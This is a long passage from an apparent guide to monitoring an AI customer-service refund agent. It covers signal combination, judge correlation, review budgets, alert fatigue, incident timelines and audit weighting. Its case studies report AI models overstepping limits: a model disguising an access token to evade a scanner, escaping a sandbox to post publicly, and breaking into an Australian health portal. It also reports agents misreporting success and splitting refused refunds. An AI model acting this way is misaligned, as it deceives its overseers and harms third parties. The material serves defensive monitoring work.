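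The judge's recall was also misleading. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault. But it flagged the matching clean runs equally often, because it was reading the same text, so its likelihood ratio for those faults was 1.

A judge told to check every step did much better, flagging 86% of the faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones. The shop still can't treat the judge's alerts as certain, because with no false alarms in 100 runs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio would be about 24. Precision would then be 55% if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 19% at the shop's base rate.

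Axelsson also doubted that people would keep responding to a system that was usually wrong. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. At the shop, nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The 4% threshold is sound only if a reviewer reads the 2,700th alert of the week as carefully as the first, which seems unlikely. Most of the false alarms come from runs with a contradiction and no other signal, so the shop should repeat the ledger query on those runs before a person sees them.

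### What the agent's own report adds

The shop can measure the value of self-reports by removing them and applying the 4% threshold again.

| | With self-reports | Without self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 736 | 700 |
| False alarms | about 2,030 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 27% | 26% |

Adding self-reports produces 36 more detections and about 49 more false alarms. If each detection is worth $50 and each alarm costs $2 to review, self-reports add about $1,630 a week, or roughly 5% of the value of the whole monitor.

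This is lower than a likelihood ratio of 20 might suggest because 140 of the 200 bad runs in which the agent admits a fault also contain a contradicted claim, so the shop would have caught them anyway. Another 24 have neither of the other signals and stay below the threshold. A fault report gives a 17% probability that a run is bad when nothing else is known, but only 2.5% once the claim check and the classifier have both found nothing. The remaining 36 runs have a classifier alert that was too weak to justify a review by itself.

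The calculation covers only the detection of false successes. It leaves out reports that explain a fault or reveal a problem no other signal covers, such as a workaround the agent used to avoid a permission limit.

### Whether a clean self-report should lower the score

When the agent reports no fault, the formula treats this as mild evidence that the run is good and multiplies the odds that the run is bad by 0.81. The alternative is to multiply by 1, so that a self-report can only raise the score. Both policies flag the same runs at the 4% threshold.

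An advantage of the discount is that it makes the probabilities accurate as long as the rates hold. If the loss avoided were $60, the threshold would be 3.3%. A classifier alert alone has a probability of 2.9% with the discount, which is below that threshold, and 3.6% without it, which is above. Without the discount, the shop would therefore review 4,946 more runs a week, and those reviews would cost about $1,250 more than they saved.

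The argument against letting clean self-reports lower the estimated probability of a false success is that the agent may stop admitting faults, which does more damage the more reliable its reports had been. If an agent admitted 80% of its false successes, its clean reports would be good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.20. When the ledger contradicted a claim but the agent reported no fault and the classifier raised no alert, the probability would be only 2.9%, and the shop would let the run pass. If an update then made the agent stop admitting faults, the same pattern would contain 280 bad runs a week, and the shop would ignore all of them because the agent had reported that everything was fine.

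Such changes are plausible, since training can reward an agent for looking successful. Measured rates can also change between versions for more benign reasons. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used judge error rates from one version of a coding agent to correct the next version's scores. The average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, so using old likelihood ratios may be worse than using none.

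Some evidence also suggests that an agent's approval of its own work can be worthless. In a small experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent approved all of its own harmful changes. A stronger model with a critical prompt approved only 40% of those changes, but it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements.

For the refund shop, it is better to let the self-report raise the score but never lower it. This policy has no drawback at the current threshold and only a small one at nearby thresholds, and it prevents any statement by the agent from cancelling a contradiction in the payment ledger.

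### Signals that share a source

Suppose the team adds a model judge that reads the agent's report form and raises an alert whenever the form reports a fault. On reviewed runs, the judge flags 20% of bad runs and 1% of good runs, the same as the self-report, so it appears to be another signal with a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the two ratios raises the probability that a run is bad from 1% to 80%, but the true probability is still the 17% implied by the self-report alone, because the judge adds no information. The shop would also start reviewing the 946 runs that have a fault report and no other original signal, because the formula would give them a 34% probability of being bad, although only 24 of them are.

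In practice, signals usually overlap only partly, and the overlap is harder to notice. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases. When the prompt contained a hint about the verdict, the judges tended to collect the right evidence and then reinterpret it to fit the hint. So if the shop's prompt includes the agent's report of success, the judge's verdict may depend on that self-report even if the judge also checks the ledger.

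However, showing a judge the agent's message doesn't always distort the verdict. Li had three judges assess software patches from 21 agent configurations, with and without the agent's final message. For failed patches, the message changed the acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by contrast, the best judge did better without the final message. Li's judges could read the patch itself, which may have made the agent's description less important.

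The team should test for overlap separately in bad and good runs, since any two useful signals will agree more often than chance across all runs. In the invented data, the classifier raises an alert on 120 of the 200 bad runs with a fault report and 480 of the 800 without one. Both shares are 60%, so the signals are independent among bad runs. If the first were 90% and the second 52%, the signals would overlap, and multiplying their ratios would give the wrong probability.

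Using judges from different companies doesn't remove the overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

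More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

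Asking one judge several times is no safer. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from the same model. The vote still missed 42 of 50 invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. In 32 of those misses, none of the three samples raised an alert, so no voting rule could have caught them.

### Learning the weights from labelled runs

Logistic regression can correct for much of this overlap. It adds a weight for each signal that is present, and the total is the natural logarithm of the odds:

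log odds = b₀ + b₁ × fault report + b₂ × contradiction + b₃ × classifier alert

Each signal is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the signals are independent, the invented rates give weights of 3.21, 4.74 and 3.35, with a starting value (b₀) of −6.86. The weights and b₀ together produce exactly the probabilities in the table of eight patterns.

When signals overlap, multiplying likelihood ratios still counts each one at full weight. Logistic regression fits all the weights together on labelled runs, so if a judge copies the self-report, the two share the weight of 3.21 rather than adding it twice. But it assumes that each signal adds the same amount whatever the others show. If a fault report is stronger evidence when the classifier also raises an alert, the team has to add a separate term for that combination.

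Because bad runs are scarce, teams often train the model on equal numbers of labelled good and bad runs, which makes its probabilities too high. At the shop, a model trained this way would give a run with a contradiction and no other signal a 92% probability of being bad, when the true figure is 10.7%. To correct this, the team subtracts the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, from the model's starting value before applying the 4% threshold.

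### When a signal is missing

If the agent never returned its report form, the software should record the signal as missing, not as "no fault". The team can leave the signal out of the product only if forms go missing equally often in good and bad runs. If 10% of bad runs and 2% of good ones have no form, a missing form has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability that the run is bad from 1% to 4.8%, which is enough for a review.

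The ledger is the signal most often missing, because a refund can take a day to appear. Until then, the shop has only the self-report and the classifier, and either one alone puts a run above the 4% threshold. Reviewing all of those runs would catch 680 bad ones but raise about 5,890 false alarms. Self-reports matter more at this stage. Without them, the shop would catch 80 fewer bad runs and have about 940 fewer false alarms.

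Waiting is often better than reviewing at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses Axelsson's problem. It notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting time. The shop can wait for the ledger to be up to date before reviewing a $40 refund, since a day's delay does little harm, but it should not wait if the agent may be about to send another $400 payment.

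### Severity levels and a fixed review budget

So far, every bad run has cost the same amount. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) point out that in many applications both the cost and the probability of an error vary from case to case. The shop can divide the $2 review cost by the loss at stake in each run. The table shows what would happen if all the week's runs had the same loss at stake.

| Loss avoided by a review | Threshold | Runs to review | Bad runs caught | False alarms |
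|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | Those with at least two signals | 512 | 166 |
| $50 | 4% | Contradictions, and fault reports with a classifier alert | 736 | 2,029 |
| $100 | 2% | Those with any signal | 904 | 7,753 |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | All | 1,000 | 99,000 |

One run can also carry several risks. If a run has a 3% chance of a false success that would cost $50 and a 0.4% chance of a permission breach that would cost $400, the expected losses are $1.50 and $1.60. Neither alone justifies a $2 review, but the $3.10 total does. For very rare and serious breaches, the shop won't have enough cases to estimate a probability, so it should review every run in which the permission log shows one.

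If the shop doesn't have enough reviewers for all the runs above the threshold, it should rank those runs by probability times loss avoided and start at the top. When all losses are equal, this means starting with the highest likelihood ratios. *Using biochemical circuits to approximately compute log-likelihood ratio for detecting persistent signals* (2019) proves that the best rule under a cap on total cost is still a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The proof follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics that such a threshold gives the highest recall for any permitted false-alarm rate.

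If every missed bad run lost the shop $50, 500 reviews a week would catch about 405 bad runs. Each of the last few reviews would cost $2 and avoid an expected loss of about $39, a strong case for hiring another reviewer. With 1,000 reviews, the shop would catch about 547 bad runs, and each of the last few reviews would avoid an expected loss of about $5. Beyond about 2,760 reviews, further reviews of this kind would cost more than they saved.

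A fixed budget also protects the team from excessive label requests when the inputs change. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studied systems that see every input without using any budget but must spend it on labels to learn whether an output was wrong. One rule requested more labels whenever the inputs looked unusual. It detected harmful changes quickly, but after a harmless change it requested nearly every label, because its trigger was based on data from before the change.

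Unusual inputs are a poor guide to whether anything is wrong. In one of Cao's tests, a model that predicted incomes in California received data from Washington, D.C., and South Dakota, where the inputs had shifted by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, D.C., but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses the inputs only to decide when to obtain labels, and bases every alarm on the labels. He also reserves part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the inputs, since errors can increase while the inputs stay the same.

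The shop could face the same problem when it starts selling a new type of product and the classifier raises an alert on every unfamiliar request. A weekly limit would keep the extra alerts from overwhelming the reviewers, but those alerts could still push more serious cases down the list. The shop should therefore reserve some reviews for contradicted claims and some for randomly chosen runs, however many alerts the classifier raises.

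## Reviewing alerts and responding to them

At the 4% threshold, the refund shop gets about 2,765 alerts a week, and nearly three in four are false. Its response to an alert should therefore have only minor consequences if the alert is wrong, unless waiting could cause irreversible damage.

### Six responses, from cheapest to most costly

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | When it fits | At the shop |
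|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alert | Almost none | The evidence is weak and the loss small | A classifier alert with no other signal |
| Ask the agent for evidence | One model call | A single record would settle the matter | "Refunded $40", with no transaction number |
| Hold an action for approval | A customer waits while someone decides | The action is hard to undo | A second $120 refund after a timeout |
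| Stop the run | Staff finish the task | The agent tries to get around a refusal | A refused $120 refund comes back as two of $60 |
| Withdraw a permission | Staff take over that kind of task | Several confirmed failures share a cause, or one breach is serious | All refunds above $100 go to staff |
| Take the system offline | Every customer loses the service | Nobody can tell how far the fault extends | Refunds reach the wrong cards |

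Asking the agent about an alert helps only if its answer includes something the shop can look up, such as a transaction number. An answer like "Yes, I confirmed the payment" doesn't resolve the alert. Stopping a run is also risky, because the agent may have cancelled the order but not yet refunded it. Whoever takes over has to check what the agent already changed.

The choice depends on severity and confidence, as the threshold did, but also on how much of the loss the shop could recover later:

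expected loss = probability × loss × share that cannot be recovered

Suppose a payment call times out and the agent wants to send the refund again. In 10% of these cases the first payment went through, and the shop recovers half of all double payments. Sending a second $120 refund therefore has an expected cost of $6. Holding it costs $3 ($2 for the check and $1 for annoying the customer), so the shop should hold it. For the $40 kettle, the expected cost of a second refund is only $2, so the retry can go ahead. If the bank reversed every double payment on request, holding a retry would never be worth the money.

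When an alert is severe but the evidence is weak, the best response is usually one the team can reverse, such as pausing a run, which can resume ten minutes later.

The last two rows of the table can be very expensive for an AI developer. After its agents reached outside systems without permission, OpenAI blocked live internet access in its research environments and served web pages from stored copies. It also paused tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

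### Checking before an action, during a run or afterwards

| When the check runs | Delay | Harm possible before anyone reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Seconds for software, minutes or hours for a person | None from an action that the check correctly stops |
| At intervals during the run | None unless an alert pauses the run | Whatever the agent can do between two checks, plus the response time |
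| After the run | None | Everything in the run, and its effects until someone responds |

OpenAI has moved from the last row towards the middle one. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, the company's monitor for internal coding agents read sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. By late October, OpenAI was checking internal coding agents and the training runs of its most advanced models at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the company was moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes between checks.

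A refund run lasts less than a minute, so the shop has to check it either before it starts or after it ends. Approving all 80,000 weekly refunds by hand would cost $160,000 at $2 each. Approving only the 2,400 above $100 would cost $4,800, which is easier to justify. Neither would prevent a false success, because the harmful action in that case is the message to the customer. The shop's software can hold the message for a few seconds while it requests a transaction number from the payment server. If none arrives, the customer should see "We have requested your refund and will confirm it when it goes through."

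Checks on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods and released to a limited group of the company's staff. In one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

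In another case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a public programming contest only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions said to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and posted to GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. Only a check before the upload would have kept the idea private.

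OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these. The records included the model's actions and its reasoning, which explicitly described avoiding the scanner. The company then built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

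To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. A team that rates severity by outcome alone will underrate such cases, so it should record both what happened and what would have happened if the action had worked.

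OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before its 20 July post, and reported no serious circumvention since then. It has not said when it first noticed the behaviour, whether a monitor or an employee raised the alarm, when the pause began, or how often the new monitor interrupts harmless work. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long any stage of the response took.

### What the reviewer does

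For an alert that needs a person, the shop's reviewer follows these steps:

1. Read the telemetry and write down a provisional verdict before opening the agent's explanation. Confident wording may sway people as it swayed some model judges.
2. Confirm the result in the outside system, which for a refund is the payment ledger.
3. Read the agent's message and its report form. They may explain the cause, and any conflict with the records belongs in the verdict.
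4. Record the verdict, the evidence for it, the time and the response. "Can't tell" must be an allowed verdict, or reviewers will guess.
5. Pass a random share of cases to a second person, who doesn't see the first verdict. The share should include cases that the first reviewer closed as harmless.

For the kettle run, a good entry would be: "False success. Refund call timed out after 30 seconds. No ledger row for order 1182 at 9.10 the next day. Agent told the customer it had paid. Staff sent $40 at 9.20." Another reviewer could check every part of this entry, whereas "Agent error, resolved" would give them nothing to check or learn from.

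Software can do some of this work first. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that, on sensitive tasks, one stage of OpenAI's system compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. Similarly, the shop's software can repeat the ledger query and attach the result to each alert.

### Overload and careless verdicts

At five minutes each, reviewing 2,765 alerts a week takes about 230 hours, enough work for six full-time reviewers. With only three reviewers, each alert gets about half that time. The reviewers will also have learned that "nothing wrong" is usually the right answer.

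Some of the better measurements of alert fatigue come from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how primary-care clinicians responded to on-screen reminders. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a patient visit, and by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The researchers found no effect of overall workload, and clinicians did not respond less to a newly introduced alert as time passed. Some reminders deserve to be ignored, so lower acceptance does not always mean worse decisions, but the results suggest that repetition contributes more to alert fatigue than overall workload does.

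There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. Human testers blocked few dangerous commands in the Claude Code comparison. Habit may partly explain this, but the testers may also not have understood the commands.

Careless verdicts are hard to spot because most of them are correct. With 27% precision, a reviewer who closes every alert unread will agree with a careful colleague 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

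kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the reviewer who closes every alert, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 73%, so kappa is zero. Now suppose two people judge the same 200 alerts. They agree on 40 bad runs and 130 good ones, and each calls another 15 bad that the other clears. They agree on 85% of cases and would agree on about 60% by chance, so kappa is about 0.62. That is respectable, but the 30 disagreements may show that the written rule is unclear.

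Other figures can reveal a problem earlier:

| Figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Time per verdict | Shorter than it takes to open the ledger |
| Ledger lookups | Closed cases in which the access log shows no lookup |
| Share closed as harmless | One reviewer far above the others, although software assigns cases at random |
| Planted cases caught | 54 of 60 early in a shift, but 39 of 60 in the last two hours |
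| Written reasons | The same sentence under dozens of different cases |

None of these proves carelessness. An experienced reviewer may be fast because the attached ledger query already contains the answer. But when a reviewer spends little time on each verdict and also scores low on planted cases, it is hard to find another explanation.

The shop should begin by combining repeated alerts. If the payment provider fails for an hour and 400 refund calls time out, the reviewer needs one alert with 400 runs attached. Managers should avoid targets for alerts closed per hour, because these reward the behaviour that the table is meant to catch.

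### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website shows how much time an organisation can lose even when it has a record of what happened. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the answer and discovered a way into non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

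The dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives them in Australian Eastern time. The break-in took place on 18 June in the United States.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
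| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found its agent's break-in to an Australian government health portal only when it reviewed billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident. It had kept records of the run, but no alarm led to the discovery. The government's systems also failed to detect the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why.

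OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. During that time, the hole in the portal remained open to anyone else who found it, whatever OpenAI did with its own model. Only Services Australia could close the hole, so telling the agency was part of containment. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. A team that runs agents should keep a list of security contacts for every outside system the agents can reach. The refund shop's list would begin with its payment provider.

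In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and the response. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) also reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

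Early information can be wrong, however. OpenAI's first email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a government briefing of 18 September repeated this and rated the incident "low impact". Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A company's account of its agent needs checking against outside records, just as the agent's own account does, and Services Australia was right to check its logs to see whether the email was complete. Neither those logs nor the agent's transcript is public, so outsiders can't determine what the agent took.

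OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the break-in and paged someone. A later case gives this some support. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident and got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape. Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a check of that test.

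### Three times to report

The Medicare dates are useful because they separate the stages. The refund shop can also record when each stage happened. The times given here for the kettle run are invented.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Kettle run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The agent sends the false message | The first alert | 24 hours |
| Time to confirm | The first alert | The reviewer's verdict | 70 minutes |
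| Time to contain | The verdict | The customer has the money, and the fault can't affect anyone else | 10 minutes |

Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the ledger, so hiring faster reviewers would barely help this customer. In the Medicare case, detection took up to 54 of the 88 days before the portal closed, and most of the rest was OpenAI's delay in telling the agency.

The shop has to start the first clock at the failure, because if it started at the alert, it would report that it had handled the kettle in 80 minutes. It should give the median and the slowest tenth for each measure, since an average hides a few very long cases. It also has to publish the share of bad runs that it detects. It may learn of the 264 bad runs a week that fall below the review threshold only through complaints, or never, and the median for the other 736 would stay at one day however long the customers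 affected by those 264 waited.

### Duties to report incidents

Some incidents also trigger legal deadlines. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The government's briefing had concluded that the Medicare incident had no regulatory implications.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55). A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will apply only when the postponed rules for those systems take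 effect.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The Medicare break-in probably falls outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

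These laws don't cover a shop that only uses someone else's model. Its most likely duty comes from the EU's general data protection law. If the agent emails one customer's address and order history to another, the shop has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. That will often be when the reviewer reaches a verdict, so the shop should record the time. An alert about personal data should never wait in the same queue as 2,000 unconfirmed refunds.

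## Recalibrating from false alarms and missed detections

The refund shop can use reviewers' verdicts to measure how often its alerts are right. But if it reviews only flagged runs, it learns only about failures the monitor caught. In the invented week, reviewers confirm 736 of about 2,765 alerts, and recall appears to be 100% because nobody has reviewed the 264 bad runs that raised no alert.

The same bias can distort the rates that the shop uses to combine its signals. The records contradict a claim in 70% of bad runs and 2% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 35. But among flagged runs, a contradiction appears in 700 of the 736 bad ones (95%) and 1,980 of the 2,029 good ones (98%), because contradictions caused most of the alerts. The ratio in those runs is about 0.97, so a team that refitted its formula on them would wrongly conclude that its best signal was almost useless.

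Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only when the result is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only positive results makes a test's recall look too high and its ability to clear healthy people look too low.

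Good precision can hide missed detections. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, so a researcher who checked a sample of them would have seen no reason to check further. But the model missed many remote jobs. In some groups of advertisements, up to 26% of those it had not labelled remote were for remote jobs.

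### Auditing the runs that raised no alert

Suppose that the shop draws a random audit sample of 1,000 from the week's 97,235 unflagged runs and finds three false successes:

estimated missed runs = 3 ÷ 1,000 × 97,235 = about 292

estimated recall = 736 ÷ (736 + 292) = about 72%

The estimate is close to the true recall in the invented data, 73.6%, but this is partly luck. An exact 95% interval for three failures in 1,000 runs is 0.06% to 0.87%, or about 60 to 850 missed runs a week. Recall could therefore be from about 46% to 92%.

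Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and need to know how much they missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways of calculating a confidence interval for recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. The usual method assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, which fails when the sample contains only a few missed documents. In simulated legal searches, the method's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. In one real evaluation, the upper end of the interval was 107%, although recall can't exceed 100%.

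Webber recommends simulating many totals consistent with the sample, calculating recall for each, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. His method brought the average coverage in the legal simulations to 95%. For the shop's audit, it gives a range of about 49% to 90%, slightly narrower than the exact interval.

A small audit can also make a monitor look perfect. With 264 bad runs among the 97,235, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 7% chance of containing none, in which case the shop would estimate recall at 100%. Webber notes that this gives people an incentive to take small samples when they evaluate their own systems. Reporting the range counters this, because the range stays wide when the sample is small.

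Recall can be low even when missed failures are a small share of all items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) considers an audit showing that missed cases make up no more than 0.5% of all items. If only 1% of items are relevant, this guarantees only that recall is at least 50%.

### Weighting the audit towards suspicious runs

The shop can learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing more runs that look suspicious. Of its unflagged runs, 5,892 have a classifier alert or a fault report too weak to justify a review, and 91,343 have no signal at all. The suspicious group makes up only 6% of these runs but contains 168 of the 264 missed failures.

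For the most precise estimate, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

group size × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of bad runs in the group. This gives about 980 for the suspicious group and 2,960 for the others, so about a quarter of the reviews should go to suspicious runs. The shop doesn't know p in advance, but last month's audit is good enough for choosing the split.

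Suppose the shop finds seven bad runs among 250 suspicious ones and one among the other 750. As with the sampled traces, the team weights each run by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each suspicious run counts as 5,892 ÷ 250, or about 24 runs, and each of the others counts as about 122. The estimate is 165 + 122 = 287 missed runs, and recall is again about 72%. Without the weights, the team would extrapolate from eight bad runs in 1,000 to 778 missed runs and a recall of only 49%.

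The table shows how much the weighted sample helps, using Webber's method throughout.

| Audit | Bad runs found | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| One week, random | 3 of 1,000 | 49% to 90% |
| One week, weighted | 7 of 250 suspicious, 1 of 750 others | 49% to 84% |
| Four weeks, random | 12 of 4,000 | 60% to 82% |
| Four weeks, weighted | 29 of 1,000 suspicious, 3 of 3,000 others | 63% to 81% |

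Weighting makes the range about a fifth narrower, which is useful but helps less than pooling four weeks. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the runs with no signal, because each failure found among them has a large weight. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that very small selection probabilities make these estimates unstable. If the shop audited 950 suspicious runs and only 50 of the others, a single failure among the 50 would add about 1,827 missed runs to the estimate and cut estimated recall to about 27%.

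*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies the same weighting to a system that matches patients with clinical trials. A clinician reviewed roughly equal numbers of cases from four groups, but one group made up 82.1% of the full set and another only 4.0%. The raw agreement rate would have reflected the sample's mix of groups, so the paper weighted each case by its group's share of the full set.

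The weights must come from known probabilities. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested this in simulations where the true answers were available. Weighting by the exact audit probability estimated recall to within 0.005 of its true value when labels arrived without delay. Using a classifier's raw scores in place of missing labels overstated precision by 0.89 in one test. A calibrated score did better but still averaged 0.862 for a group of unchecked cases whose true rate was 0.960.

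Customer complaints can't replace the audit. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) develops corrections that assume that, among cases with the same test result, the decision to check a case doesn't depend on the true answer. Complaints violate that assumption because a customer whose refund never arrived is far more likely to write in. The shop should still investigate complaints but not count them as randomly selected runs.

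Unflagged runs also need the same standard of evidence as flagged ones. In a study of lung scans described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results received the reference test, and researchers used a different standard for the other 74. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that the resulting bias can go in either direction. The shop would create the same problem if it checked alerts against the ledger but asked a model judge about the audit sample.

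The shop can put audited runs in the ordinary review queue, with the ledger query attached but without showing whether the monitor raised an alert. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used this kind of blinding in an audit of 1,000 research papers, where the human reviewer saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons. Because of the audit, the paper corrected one of the AI's counts by multiplying it by about 0.42.

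OpenAI continuously audits its first layer, a set of internal-state classifiers. NDTV Profit reports that the company takes a random 5% of the activity they clear and sends it to the next layer, a model-based reviewer. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still finding out whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample can reveal misbehaviour that the classifiers miss, but not if the reviewer misses it too, so a team still needs people to review some runs that passed every layer.

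Random samples also often miss rare incidents. *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only through a 0.2% sample, and that the unauthorised access during its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of the traffic.

### Updating the monitor

The audit and the reviewed alerts give the shop two lists, one of false alarms and one of missed detections. Changing the threshold immediately would be easy, but it could hide the fault that caused the errors. A monthly update should leave the threshold until last:

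1. Sort each error by the layer that failed.
2. Re-estimate how often each signal appears in bad and good runs, using the audit weights.
3. Compare the stated probabilities with what happened.
4. Refit the formula.
5. Test it on later weeks that played no part in the fitting.
6. Recalculate the threshold from the current costs.

For the sorting, the team works through the run from the first record to the reviewer's verdict and looks for the earliest fault.

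| What the team finds | Layer that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The refund call left no span | Recording | Restore the missing records |
| The query matched last month's refund | Claim check | Match the order number and date |
| "The money is on its way" scored 0.02 | Classifier | Add labelled examples of such wording |
| A reviewer closed a correct alert as harmless | Human review | Clarify the rule or reduce the workload |
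| Every layer worked, and the run scored 2.9% | None | Check the probabilities before changing anything |

The last row describes an acceptable miss if the shop's probabilities are accurate, because a score of 2.9% is below the review threshold.

Recent labels may also be misleading, because bad runs can take longer to confirm than good ones. In one simulation in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, labels for positive cases took 12 times as long to arrive, on average, as labels for negative cases. If the shop closes its weekly figures before late complaints and ledger corrections arrive, the latest week will always look better than it was.

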